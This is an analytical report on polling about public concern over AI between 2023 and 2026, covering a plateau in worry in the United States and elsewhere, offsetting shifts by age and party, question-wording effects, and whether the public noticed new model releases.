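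YouGov has a longer British series on a narrower question, the likely causes of human extinction, which it also asked Americans about in August 2025. In Britain, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% did in February 2022. The share rose to 17% in YouGov (2023), a poll published shortly after senior figures in the field signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI was the only cause on the list that more people chose than in February 2022.

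YouGov doesn't appear to have published a later reading, so this series shows the 2023 jump but not what happened afterwards. It is also an awkward measure of worry about AI because people can pick at most three threats, so a new fear of war could push AI down the list without making anyone less worried about it. In 2023, AI was far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and the share of people who thought humanity was likely to die out in their lifetime had not risen from the previous year.

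When YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 75% said they were, including 29% who were very concerned. As in the American polls, far more people express concern about AI when they aren't asked to weigh it against other dangers.

British expectations of AI's future abilities barely changed in the first year of the plateau. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that 47% of UK residents believed AI could reach human-level intelligence by the 2030s, compared with 49% a year earlier. Steady nervousness that year can therefore be explained without assuming that people had grown used to an AI future that seemed to be getting closer.

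Party politics is unlikely to have kept British opinion steady. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, asked about eight uses of AI and found that right-wing respondents generally saw more benefit relative to their concerns than left-wing ones did, but the link was fairly weak and depended on the use. Views also varied greatly between uses. On average, respondents thought the benefits outweighed their concerns for detecting cancer in scans and for facial recognition in policing, but not for driverless cars or mental health chatbots. A general question about nervousness doesn't show these differences.

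British polls had found widespread worry about AI by 2026, but most have no earlier results for comparison. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), found in June 2026 that 41% of adults did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. When ONS asked about the issues facing the country, people most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy.

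The evidence of an actual rise in concern dates from September 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of public warnings about AI. The same month, Ipsos (2026) reported that British anxiety about technology in general had reached a record, but people may dislike technology for reasons unrelated to AI.

Ipsos's nervousness question shows no such rise in Britain. Ipsos ran the previous three editions of the survey between March and June. If it did the same in 2026, its figure of 62% predates the September warnings, and British worry may have started rising only in the summer or autumn. Alternatively, people who were already nervous may have become more alarmed, which neither this question nor Pew's would measure.

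### Did concern stop rising only where it was already high?

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In the median country of the 25 covered by Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in ten others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, so it reached people whom Ipsos's online surveys miss. Pew has only one reading for these countries, so its data can't show whether concern there was rising or falling.

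Nervousness about AI rose little after 2023, even in countries where fewer people were nervous to begin with. On Ipsos's figures, the share who were nervous rose over the next two years by an average of 1.6 points in the 13 countries where it had been 50% or lower in 2023, and by 0.6 points in the 16 countries where it had been higher. That difference is well within what chance would produce, given how much individual countries varied. The figures therefore give little support to the idea that concern levelled off in the United States because most people who were inclined to worry already did. If that were the reason, nervousness should have kept rising in the countries that started lower.

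Japan, the least nervous country, does fit the theory, as do Colombia and Hungary. But nervousness was 46% in both 2023 and 2025 in Germany and Argentina, and it fell from 44% to 40% in South Korea, even though more than half the population in each of these three countries was not already nervous in 2023.

Concern also levelled off outside the United States, including in countries where most people weren't already worried. The pattern was clearest in the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and less consistent elsewhere. An American election or the American job market may have influenced the polls there, but neither explains well why nervousness also stopped rising in France and Germany, at a level 14 to 18 points lower.

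## Could a steady average hide people changing their minds?

Yes, and in the United States it did. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. It also rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten points among Republicans.

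Offsetting shifts occur when different groups change their views in opposite directions and the overall average stays the same. They count against any explanation of the plateau that applies equally to everyone. If Americans had simply grown bored with AI news, for instance, concern should have been about as flat among young adults as among their parents.

### Younger adults caught up with older ones

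A group's contribution to a change in the national figure is its share of the population multiplied by the change within the group. The population shares in this table are approximate, but they reproduce the national figure to within one percentage point in all six surveys for which Pew Research Center reports results by age.

| More concerned than excited (%) | Share of adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Contribution to national change, 2023–26 (points) |
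|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 20% | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | +2.6 |
| 30–49 | 33% | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 | +1.0 |
| 50–64 | 24% | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 | −2.9 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 | −0.5 |
| All adults, as published | 100% | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 0 |

A 13-point rise among a fifth of the population adds 0.20 × 13 = 2.6 points to the national figure, and the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 subtracts 2.9 points. The other two groups together add about half a point, leaving a net rise of roughly a quarter of a point, which is far too small for a survey to detect.

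The two large shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each of these groups made up only half its proper share of Pew's samples, and weighting doubled the variance, the margin of error on each change would be about eight points. The changes in the other two groups are small enough to be due to chance.

Between August 2023 and August 2024, concern fell by one to three points in every age group, so the groups weren't offsetting each other. They diverged only after that, when concern among under-30s rose by eight points in each of the next two surveys. Offsetting shifts between age groups therefore can't explain why concern stopped rising in the first place, though they help explain why the national figure still hadn't moved by 2026.

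Before the plateau, concern rose in every age group. From 2021 to 2023, it rose by 11 points among under-30s, 14 points among people aged 30 to 49, and 18 points in both older groups. By 2023, the share who were mostly concerned was 19 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest, but by 2026 the gap had shrunk to four points.

Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so nearly everyone who left the concerned group must have joined those who felt both equally. Among under-30s, the share who felt both equally fell by about seven points, and the share who were more excited fell by six.

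Between 2024 and 2026, general concern about AI fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, but the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years did not fall. It was 69% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Among under-30s, both measures rose, with the share expecting fewer jobs up from 61% to 73%. Worry about work could plausibly explain the rise in concern among the young, but it's hard to say why the older group became less concerned.

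A very different survey also shows the generations moving apart. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, since updated with data to May 2026) describes an automated poll that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Older people were more supportive than younger ones, and the difference grew over time. The sample comes from an opt-in panel with few older members (412 of the 8,551 respondents were 65 or over), so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

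### Republicans and Democrats changed places

In 2021, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Pew Research Center found that the gap had closed by June 2025, and in the 2026 figures that Roser quotes, Democrats were the more concerned party. These figures count independents with the party they lean towards.

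| More concerned than excited (%) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Contribution to national change, 2023–26 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59 | 50 | 49 | −5 |
| Democrats | 46 | 51 | 56 | +5 |
| All adults | 52 | 50 | 52 | 0 |

The contributions are based on each party making up half the country and leave out the few people who lean towards neither. This crude method gives national figures of 52.5%, 50.5% and 52.5%, which are close to the published ones.

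Up to June 2025, falling concern among Republicans lowered the national figure by 4.5 points, while rising concern among Democrats raised it by 2.5. Over the following year, rising concern among Democrats added another 2.5 points, while concern among Republicans hardly changed.

The party shift can't fully explain the age shift, even though older Americans are more likely to be Republicans. If Republicans of every age had become ten points less concerned and Democrats of every age ten points more concerned, concern would have fallen by only two points in an age group that was 60% Republican and risen by three in one that was 35% Republican. Even with that wide a party gap between the generations, the predicted shifts are much smaller than the 12 and 13 points that Pew found, so something connected with age itself must also have contributed.

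Republicans and Democrats also moved in opposite directions on confidence in AI companies, leaving the overall figure unchanged. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 59% of adults in both 2024 and 2026 had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over those two years, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

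### Fear of extinction grew on one side only

By contrast, concern about AI ending the human race rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, compared with 45% and 44% of conservatives. Even if each poll had questioned only 300 liberals, their 19-point rise would exceed the margin of error of about 11 points.

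Conservatives did not become less afraid, so they did not offset the rise among liberals. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, their change alone would add nearly six points to the national figure. That figure could have stayed flat from 2023 to 2026 only if moderates had become much less afraid. The extinction question doesn't show the offsetting that kept Pew's average level.

As early as 2023, Republicans were only slightly more likely than Democrats to think AI could threaten humanity's existence, but they were clearly more concerned about AI in daily life. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's account of a YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday pose such a threat. Pew's survey that summer found Republicans 13 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned about AI in daily life.

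By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on a range of questions, though the size of the gap varied a lot. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". When YouGov asked about the danger of any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but the wide gap on "very serious" risks suggests that Pew's question, which doesn't let people say how strongly they feel, may understate how far apart the parties are.

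### Did voters follow their leaders?

Political scientists' standard explanation for this kind of divergence is that, on subjects few people have studied, voters take their positions from politicians and media figures they already trust. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to legal immigration, traces this theory of elite cues to work by John Zaller in 1992. According to research it cites, cues are more likely to work when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, or when they think the politicians share their beliefs. AI is complex and few voters know much about it, so cues seem likely to work there. But according to the same research, it is unclear how much people rely on them.

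Party leaders did diverge on AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it held back innovation, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

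Some company leaders changed their emphasis too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed a licensing agency. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

But Republican voters heard mixed messages. Tech Brew describes a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a plan to restrict state AI laws. A Republican who took cues from the populist wing would have had little reason to stop worrying.

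Pew's party figures are too far apart in time to date the fall in Republican concern, which could have happened at any point between August 2023 and June 2025. In Jones's daily poll, average Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed higher. That was after Trump won the election but before he took office or revoked Biden's order. The poll has only about 330 respondents a month to divide between the parties, so the date of the crossover could easily be off by a month or two. Still, the crossover doesn't look like a response to the change of tone in early 2025.

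Another mechanism, Jones suggests, is that people support powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power in Washington. A Republican may feel easier about AI simply because Republicans now run the government that oversees it, even if nobody has said anything about AI.

Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions on regulation. Pew Research Center found that from 2024 to February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. In March 2025, Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than their own country (36%). Opinion of AI companies also split along party lines, although the companies, unlike the government, had not changed hands. Their executives' move closer to the new administration may explain the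 split.

A survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. This doesn't rule out a party explanation, because the survey used data from October 2025, when the parties may still have been close to level. Four months earlier, Pew had found concern at 50% in one party and 51% in the other, with one falling and the other rising. A single survey taken around the time the two crossed would find no party difference, however fast each was changing.

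The subjects that divide the parties provide better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a probability-based panel what effect AI would have over the next ten years. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect on the United States as a whole. Democrats were more negative by 16 points on jobs (66% to 50%) and 21 points on the environment (58% to 37%). On medical research, which the survey covered in the spring, 57% of each party expected a positive effect. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the environment long before chatbots, so some of the gap probably comes from people fitting AI into older disagreements.

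Party politics probably contributed to the offsetting shifts, more through trust in whoever runs the government than through what leaders said about AI risk. But it doesn't explain why conservative fear of extinction was no lower in 2026 than in 2023, although it may have dipped in between, or why concern also levelled off in countries that had no comparable change of government.

### How many people changed their minds?

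Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster questions a separate sample each time. They show how the population changed but not which people did. If 52% of adults are mostly concerned in two surveys, it's possible that nobody changed their mind between them, but as many as 96% could have. That would happen if the other 48% all became mostly concerned and an equal number went the other way.

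Breaking the results down by age narrows this range a little. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the age groups' contributions add up to about 7 (2.6 + 1.0 + 2.9 + 0.5). If the same people had stayed in each group, at least 7% of adults would have had to change their answers between 2023 and 2026.

The age groups didn't keep exactly the same members, because people get older. Over nearly three years, about a quarter of the under-30s turned 30, and people who had been 15 to 17 took their place. But newcomers can't account for much of the change in concern, so most of it must have come from people who changed their minds. If concern had stayed at 42% among the other three-quarters of the under-30s, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mostly concerned to bring the group up to 55%. In the 50-to-64 group, about a fifth of the members were new. With no change among the rest, concern would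 have fallen to 47% only if none of the newcomers were concerned.

Some researchers deliberately avoid questioning the same person twice. Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave of their survey, so that each wave was a fresh sample recruited in the same way. Many members of Pew's panel have probably answered the concern question more than once, but Pew reports its trend as a series of separate national results.

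Panel data can show who changed their minds, because they record the same people's answers at several dates. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Their average view of AI's effect on the country changed little. The share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3.

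The width of that range also gives a rough idea of how many individuals moved. Score each person +1 for joining the group that expects a negative effect, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying put. When the average change is close to zero, the variance of these scores is almost exactly the share of people who moved, so

share who moved ≈ *n* × SE²,

where SE is the standard error of the average change and *n* is the number of respondents after allowing for weighting. The standard error here is about 1.9 points. Weighting reduces the 1,241 panellists to the equivalent of about 740, if the survey's overall design effect of 1.67 applies to changes as well. The result is about 26%. Roughly a quarter of the panel crossed the line in four months, in nearly equal numbers each way, and the average barely moved.

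Opposition to new data centres, by contrast, rose by 12.5 points among the same panellists. A similar calculation, adjusted for that rise, suggests that about a quarter of them changed sides on this question too, but mostly in one direction, with around 19% becoming opponents and 7% ceasing to be opponents.

Some of this switching isn't a real change of mind. A person undecided between "equal" and "somewhat negative" might pick either on a given day. The correlation between people's two answers on AI's national effect was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would mean none. Two interviews aren't enough to separate real change from careless or borderline answers. A third would help because real changes, unlike random errors, tend to build up, so the first and third answers would agree less closely than the first and second.

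The Annenberg panel also covers only four months of 2026. There appear to be no published panel results on AI concern for 2023 to 2025, so nobody can say how much individual people changed their minds during the plateau.

### Could the questions have hidden a rise?

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure can't rise further, either because the answer scale has no higher option or because everyone likely to choose the top answer already has. If Pew's question had reached a ceiling in 2023, concern could have kept growing without showing up in the results.

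The age and party results make a ceiling on concern unlikely. Concern kept rising among under-30s and Democrats, and a ceiling can't explain why it fell among Republicans and people aged 50 to 64. The highest figure for any age group was 61%, among the oldest adults in 2023. If every group had reached that level, the national figure would have been nine points higher than it was. However, these figures would not show whether people who were already mostly concerned became more worried.

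YouGov's extinction question had even more room for concern to rise, since fewer than one in five people chose its top answer in 2023. The largest change that year was at the bottom of the scale, where the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% in April (YouGov, 2023) to 23% in November (YouGov, 2023). The headline figure for total concern fell only three points, so it reflects little of this increase in people who dismissed the danger outright.

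The middle option in Pew's question is a more serious limitation. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Gallup's 2026 survey on AI's harm and good has a neutral option, and only 9% gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered only "more harm" or "more good", and 34% chose good while 55% chose harm. The two surveys also differ in wording and method, but the gap suggests that many people who choose the middle answer lean one way or the other. Someone could shift from leaning positive to leaning negative and still give the middle answer, so Pew's published shares would stay the same.

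People's answers about AI probably weren't mostly random, though many people may hold their opinions so weakly that they make up an answer on the spot. If answers were mostly random, the errors would cancel out and keep the average steady whatever happened in AI, but each person's answers would hardly correlate over time. In the Annenberg panel, people's answers about AI's national effect were almost as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Random answers also wouldn't produce steady trends among the young or among Democrats.

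Weakly held opinions can shift quickly when an issue becomes concrete. In a discussion for The Argument, Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular before it happened, but polls at the time gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Steady survey results on AI could be just as poor a guide to how people would react to a crisis.

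There is a separate objection to YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI might wipe out humanity. People might say "very" because extinction would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely. The result would then overstate how many people see a real danger.

The April 2023 poll that listed nine possible causes of extinction provides a test of this. Extinction is equally final whatever causes it, so anyone who answered only on how bad it would be should have expressed concern about all nine. YouGov found that only one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, which included an alien invasion and a global inability to have children. People who answered only on severity could therefore account for at most about ten of the 46 points of concern about AI, although many others may have considered both severity and likelihood. Rethink Priorities avoided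 this ambiguity in the same month by asking separately about worry and about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

Milder wording produces much higher levels of concern. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is a much weaker claim than that AI *will* end the human race, though some of the difference from YouGov's figures may be due to the later date. Wording can't explain the 19-point rise among liberals, because YouGov repeated its question. Extinction was also no worse a prospect in 2026 than in 2023, so the rise must come from something else, such as believing it had become more likely or thinking about it more often.

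## Did the public notice the new AI systems, and did each surprise them less?

Nearly all Americans had heard of AI, but many had not heard of the individual systems that impressed specialists. In February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 caused a sharp fall in technology shares, 57% of registered voters had never heard of DeepSeek. No pollster seems to have followed the same people from one release to the next, so it is harder to say whether each release surprised people less than the one before. In March 2026, about half of adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

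The age groups began moving in opposite directions only after August 2024, so something else must have stopped concern from rising in the year before. A new system can leave concern unchanged because people don't notice it, expected it, or have grown tired of such announcements. These explanations are easy to confuse because they all predict that concern will stay flat.

### Which releases can the polls test?

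A pollster can test whether the public reacted to a release only if they asked the same question shortly before and after it. The table shows the pairs of poll results closest to each main release from GPT-4 to late 2025.

| Date | Release | What was new | Closest readings of the same question | Change (points) | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | A much stronger model for ChatGPT | Pew, mostly concerned: Dec 2022 and Aug 2023 | +14 | Under 3 |
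| Feb 2024 | Sora (preview) | Realistic video from a written description | YouGov, extinction: Nov 2023 and Mar 2024 | −4 | 5.0 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Natural spoken conversation | YouGov, extinction: Mar and Dec 2024 | −3 | 5.7 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | Reasoning at length before answering | Same pair as GPT-4o | −3 | 5.7 |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Sora (public release) | Paying users could make videos | YouGov, extinction: Dec 2024 and Mar 2025 | +1 | 5.7 |
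| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | A cheap Chinese reasoning model | Same pair as Sora's public release | +1 | 5.7 |
| 20 May 2025 | Veo 3 | Google's video generator, with matching sound | YouGov, negative for society: Apr and Jun 2025 | +6 | 5.6 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI's long-awaited successor to GPT-4 | YouGov, negative for society: Jun and Aug 2025 | −2 | 5.6 |
| 30 Sep 2025 | Sora 2 | A better video model with its own social app | YouGov, positive for society: Aug 2025 and Jan 2026 | −6 | 5.0 |

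The date for GPT-4 comes from Humanist Perspectives (2023), and the dates for Sora come from Wikipedia's *Sora (text-to-video model)*. Some of these dates are ambiguous because OpenAI demonstrated systems months before releasing them widely. It showed Sora's videos ten months before anyone could pay to use the model, and it demonstrated GPT-4o's voice in May 2024, but most subscribers didn't get it until September. By the time people could try either system, many had already seen what it could do.

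The polls can't isolate GPT-4's effect on public concern. The period in which Pew recorded its 14-point jump also includes ChatGPT's first eight months and the open letter calling for a pause. YouGov first asked about extinction three weeks after GPT-4 came out, so it has no earlier result to compare. Veo 3 and GPT-5 are the best tests because the polls before and after each release were only about two months apart.

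Pessimism about AI's effect on society was up six points after Veo 3, slightly more than chance would easily explain, but other news that spring could have caused the rise. The figure was down two points after GPT-5, well within the margin of error. YouGov began that August poll the day after the release, so some respondents may not have heard about it.

The drop in optimism after Sora 2 may only reflect an unusually high figure in August 2025. The share expecting positive effects from AI fell from 32% that month to 26% in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), but it had also been 26% in June 2025.

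These polls could also have missed quite large effects. If the true change in concern equalled the margin of error, a pair of polls would detect it only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, the real change has to be 2.8 times the standard error, which is about eight points for two YouGov polls and about three points for two Pew polls.

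Pew Research Center's larger samples can't isolate the effect of a single release, but they do limit how much several together could have raised concern. Concern was 51% in Pew's August 2024 survey and 50% in its June 2025 survey, and o1-preview, Sora, DeepSeek R1 and Veo 3 were all released to the public in between. Given the margin of error of about two points, those releases together can hardly have raised concern by more than a point or so, unless something else was lowering it. Gallup's harm figure was also unchanged, at 31% in surveys that ended a week before GPT-4o's release and a week before Veo 3's.

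### Had people heard of them?

The polling company Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters about ChatGPT and DeepSeek in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which it ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Only 19% had never heard of ChatGPT, compared with 57% for DeepSeek. Another 26% had heard of DeepSeek but didn't know much about it, and the remaining 17% were at least somewhat familiar with it.

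If a release affects only the people who have heard of it, the effect is hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose the news about DeepSeek raised concern by ten points among the 43% who had heard of it. The national figure would rise by 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 points, less than the margin of error on YouGov's polls. Concern in the aware group would have to rise by about 19 points for a comparison of two such polls to have a good chance of detecting the change.

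Many people who did follow the story may also have thought it was about China or the stock market rather than AI's abilities. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in a day, that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and that President Trump called it a wake-up call. When Issues & Insights (2025) polled 1,478 adults at the end of that January, its first question was how concerned they were about China overtaking the United States in AI. People could have become worried about China or their savings and still felt much the same about AI in daily life.

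Few brands apart from ChatGPT became household names. Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025), a July survey, found that 85% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT and 76% had heard of Google's Gemini. About half knew of Microsoft Copilot, and fewer knew of the other five products listed. USC (2025), a tracking survey by the University of South Carolina, found that among people who named the AI assistants they used, 83% had used ChatGPT by July and 12% had tried DeepSeek.

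Video seems to have reached more people. Copyleaks' *83% Fear AI Video Manipulation Following Sora’s Launch* reports an October 2025 survey of 3,738 adults, in which 60% had heard of Sora and 42% had seen examples of its output. Copyleaks sells software that detects AI-made content, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people have heard of Sora. Over a third hadn't heard of it, even though OpenAI had first shown it 20 months earlier.

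People can know an AI product's name without noticing what AI can do, and they can miss good AI video because it looks real. A few weeks after the Sora preview, Variety's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test* (2024) reported that most US adults misjudged whether a person or AI had made five of the eight videos they watched. In March 2026, 28% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that they had shared a video before finding out that AI had made it.

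Improvements in reasoning are even harder for most people to see. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails would have noticed little difference when models became much better at mathematics and programming. Rethink Priorities expected worry to respond to "publicly legible developments in AI", and many of the advances of 2024 and early 2025 were not easy for the public to notice.

### Would more people have worried if they had noticed?

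Not noticing the new AI systems could explain why public concern levelled off only if noticing them would have worried people. People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned about it, but also more excited. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the first group, 44% were very or somewhat excited, compared with 12% in the second.

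Fear of extinction follows a similar pattern. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 36% of all respondents were concerned about it, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. But on Pew's question in 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were less likely to be mostly concerned than those who had heard a little, perhaps because learning about AI increases excitement as well as concern.

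These figures compare different people, and those already worried or excited about AI may seek out information about it, so changes over time are more useful here. In the South Carolina tracker, the share who had heard a lot or a great deal about AI rose from 36% in November 2024 to 44% in July 2025. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited, on a question similar to Pew's, fell from 33% to 26%, though the share who thought AI had had a mostly negative effect on society rose from 22% to 28%.

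The tracker's figure for concern is about half of Pew's, so its sample or method must differ a good deal. Its figures therefore aren't a reliable guide to how many Americans are concerned, but they show that awareness can grow quickly without concern also growing.

### Did people think AI was getting better?

The public noticed the new AI systems a little. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share saying AI performs worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed moved to "about as well", not to "better". Opinion on AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed, and "worse" was a more common answer than "better" for every task in both surveys.

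These changes are small given how much AI improved over the three years, so they are probably the best evidence that the public missed a large part of the progress. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most people can't easily check AI's work on these tasks. For example, a patient who gets medical advice from a chatbot may not know whether it is better than last year's.

People may also raise their standards as the technology improves. In the South Carolina tracker, the share of people using AI to write or plan communications who rated it effective fell from 61% to 52% between November 2024 and July 2025, but the share of users who said AI had improved their productivity rose from 69% to 80%. Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, found that only six in ten Americans counted chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational robots as examples of AI. They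 suggest that people may use the term for whatever machines can't do yet, in which case people would stop treating past breakthroughs as evidence about AI.

Better performance could also make some people less worried. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs asked Americans to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe. The most common main reason was that AI makes mistakes or gives false information (21%), while 8% named AI acting on its own. A more accurate model would reassure someone worried about mistakes, but it might alarm someone worried about AI acting on its own.

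Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 people between April and late August 2025, a period when both Veo 3 and GPT-5 were released. Net trust in AI's safety (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) fell from −43 to −46. If only about 1.5 in every 100 people switched from trust to distrust, net trust would fall by three points.

### How expected releases lose their force

People who notice every release can still stop reacting, if each one tells them less than the last. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. Take someone who is unsure whether AI progress is fast or slow. After a new release,

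new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability of fast progress divided by the probability of slow progress. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the release would be if progress were fast than if it were slow.

Suppose this person first gives fast progress a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. Then ChatGPT appears, which seems nine times as likely if progress is fast than if it isn't. The odds become 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability becomes 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. After that, even a sceptic expects chatbots to keep improving somewhat, so later releases are much weaker evidence of fast progress. In this example, they are only 1.5 times as likely if progress is fast.

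| | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Belief in fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the first surprise | 9 | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| After the next release | 1.5 | 3.38 | 77.1% |
| After another | 1.5 | 5.06 | 83.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the polls, with one large jump and then small steps. A survey question with a few fixed answers would make the later steps even smaller. If this person tells Pew they are "more concerned than excited" whenever they think fast progress is more likely than not, their answer changes once, after ChatGPT, and then stays the same, even if they never grow bored or tired of the subject.

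The example also shows why people who update their beliefs this way shouldn't expect to become steadily more convinced. Suppose an impressive release has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow, which gives the ratio of 1.5. A disappointing release then has a 10% chance if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow, a ratio of 0.25, and would cut the belief from 69% to 36%. Someone who is 69% confident that progress is fast should expect to be impressed about 81% of the time. Their average belief after the next release is therefore 0.81 × 77% + 0.19 × 36%, which is still about 69%. Their belief would keep rising on average only if they kept underestimating AI.

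Some commentators treated GPT-5 as a disappointment. AP (2025) reported that observers were watching the release for signs of whether AI was still advancing rapidly or reaching a plateau, and Fathom, an AI governance organisation, quotes one verdict as "Overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming." CSET gives a more mixed account, in which the most capable version of GPT-5 topped two well-known rankings. In the example, a disappointing release would lower the belief from 83.5% to 56%, which is still above one half, so the answer to Pew would not change.

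The example depends on the assumption that believing in fast progress makes people worried, but some people expect fast progress and look forward to it.

### Did people see it coming?

In 2023, some Americans already expected very rapid AI progress. Anthis and colleagues surveyed US adults that year, asking when several milestones would arrive. The typical answer was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. AGI usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task, so expecting it three years before human-level AI is odd. Many respondents were probably guessing at unfamiliar terms.

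Taken literally, those forecasts were far bolder than specialists' forecasts. *When Will AI Transform Society?* summarises a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A person who expected AGI by 2025 would have seen GPT-5 as slower progress than they had predicted.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found much more cautious expectations among the Swedish public, its main subject. Only 28% expected AI that could do every kind of job as well as people, and they put it more than 20 years away. Nervousness levelled off across Western Europe too, so it seems unlikely that people everywhere stayed calm because they had foreseen rapid progress. Swedes with such distant forecasts should have found much of that progress surprising, if they noticed it.

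Americans also seem to expect less of AI when pollsters ask about particular jobs. In March 2025, 60% of respondents told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Five months later, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years.

| AI compared with professionals (%) | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
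|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42 | 22 | 57 | 14 |
| Creating software | 29 | 27 | 44 | 19 |
| Conducting scientific research | 24 | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20 | 43 | 32 | 32 |
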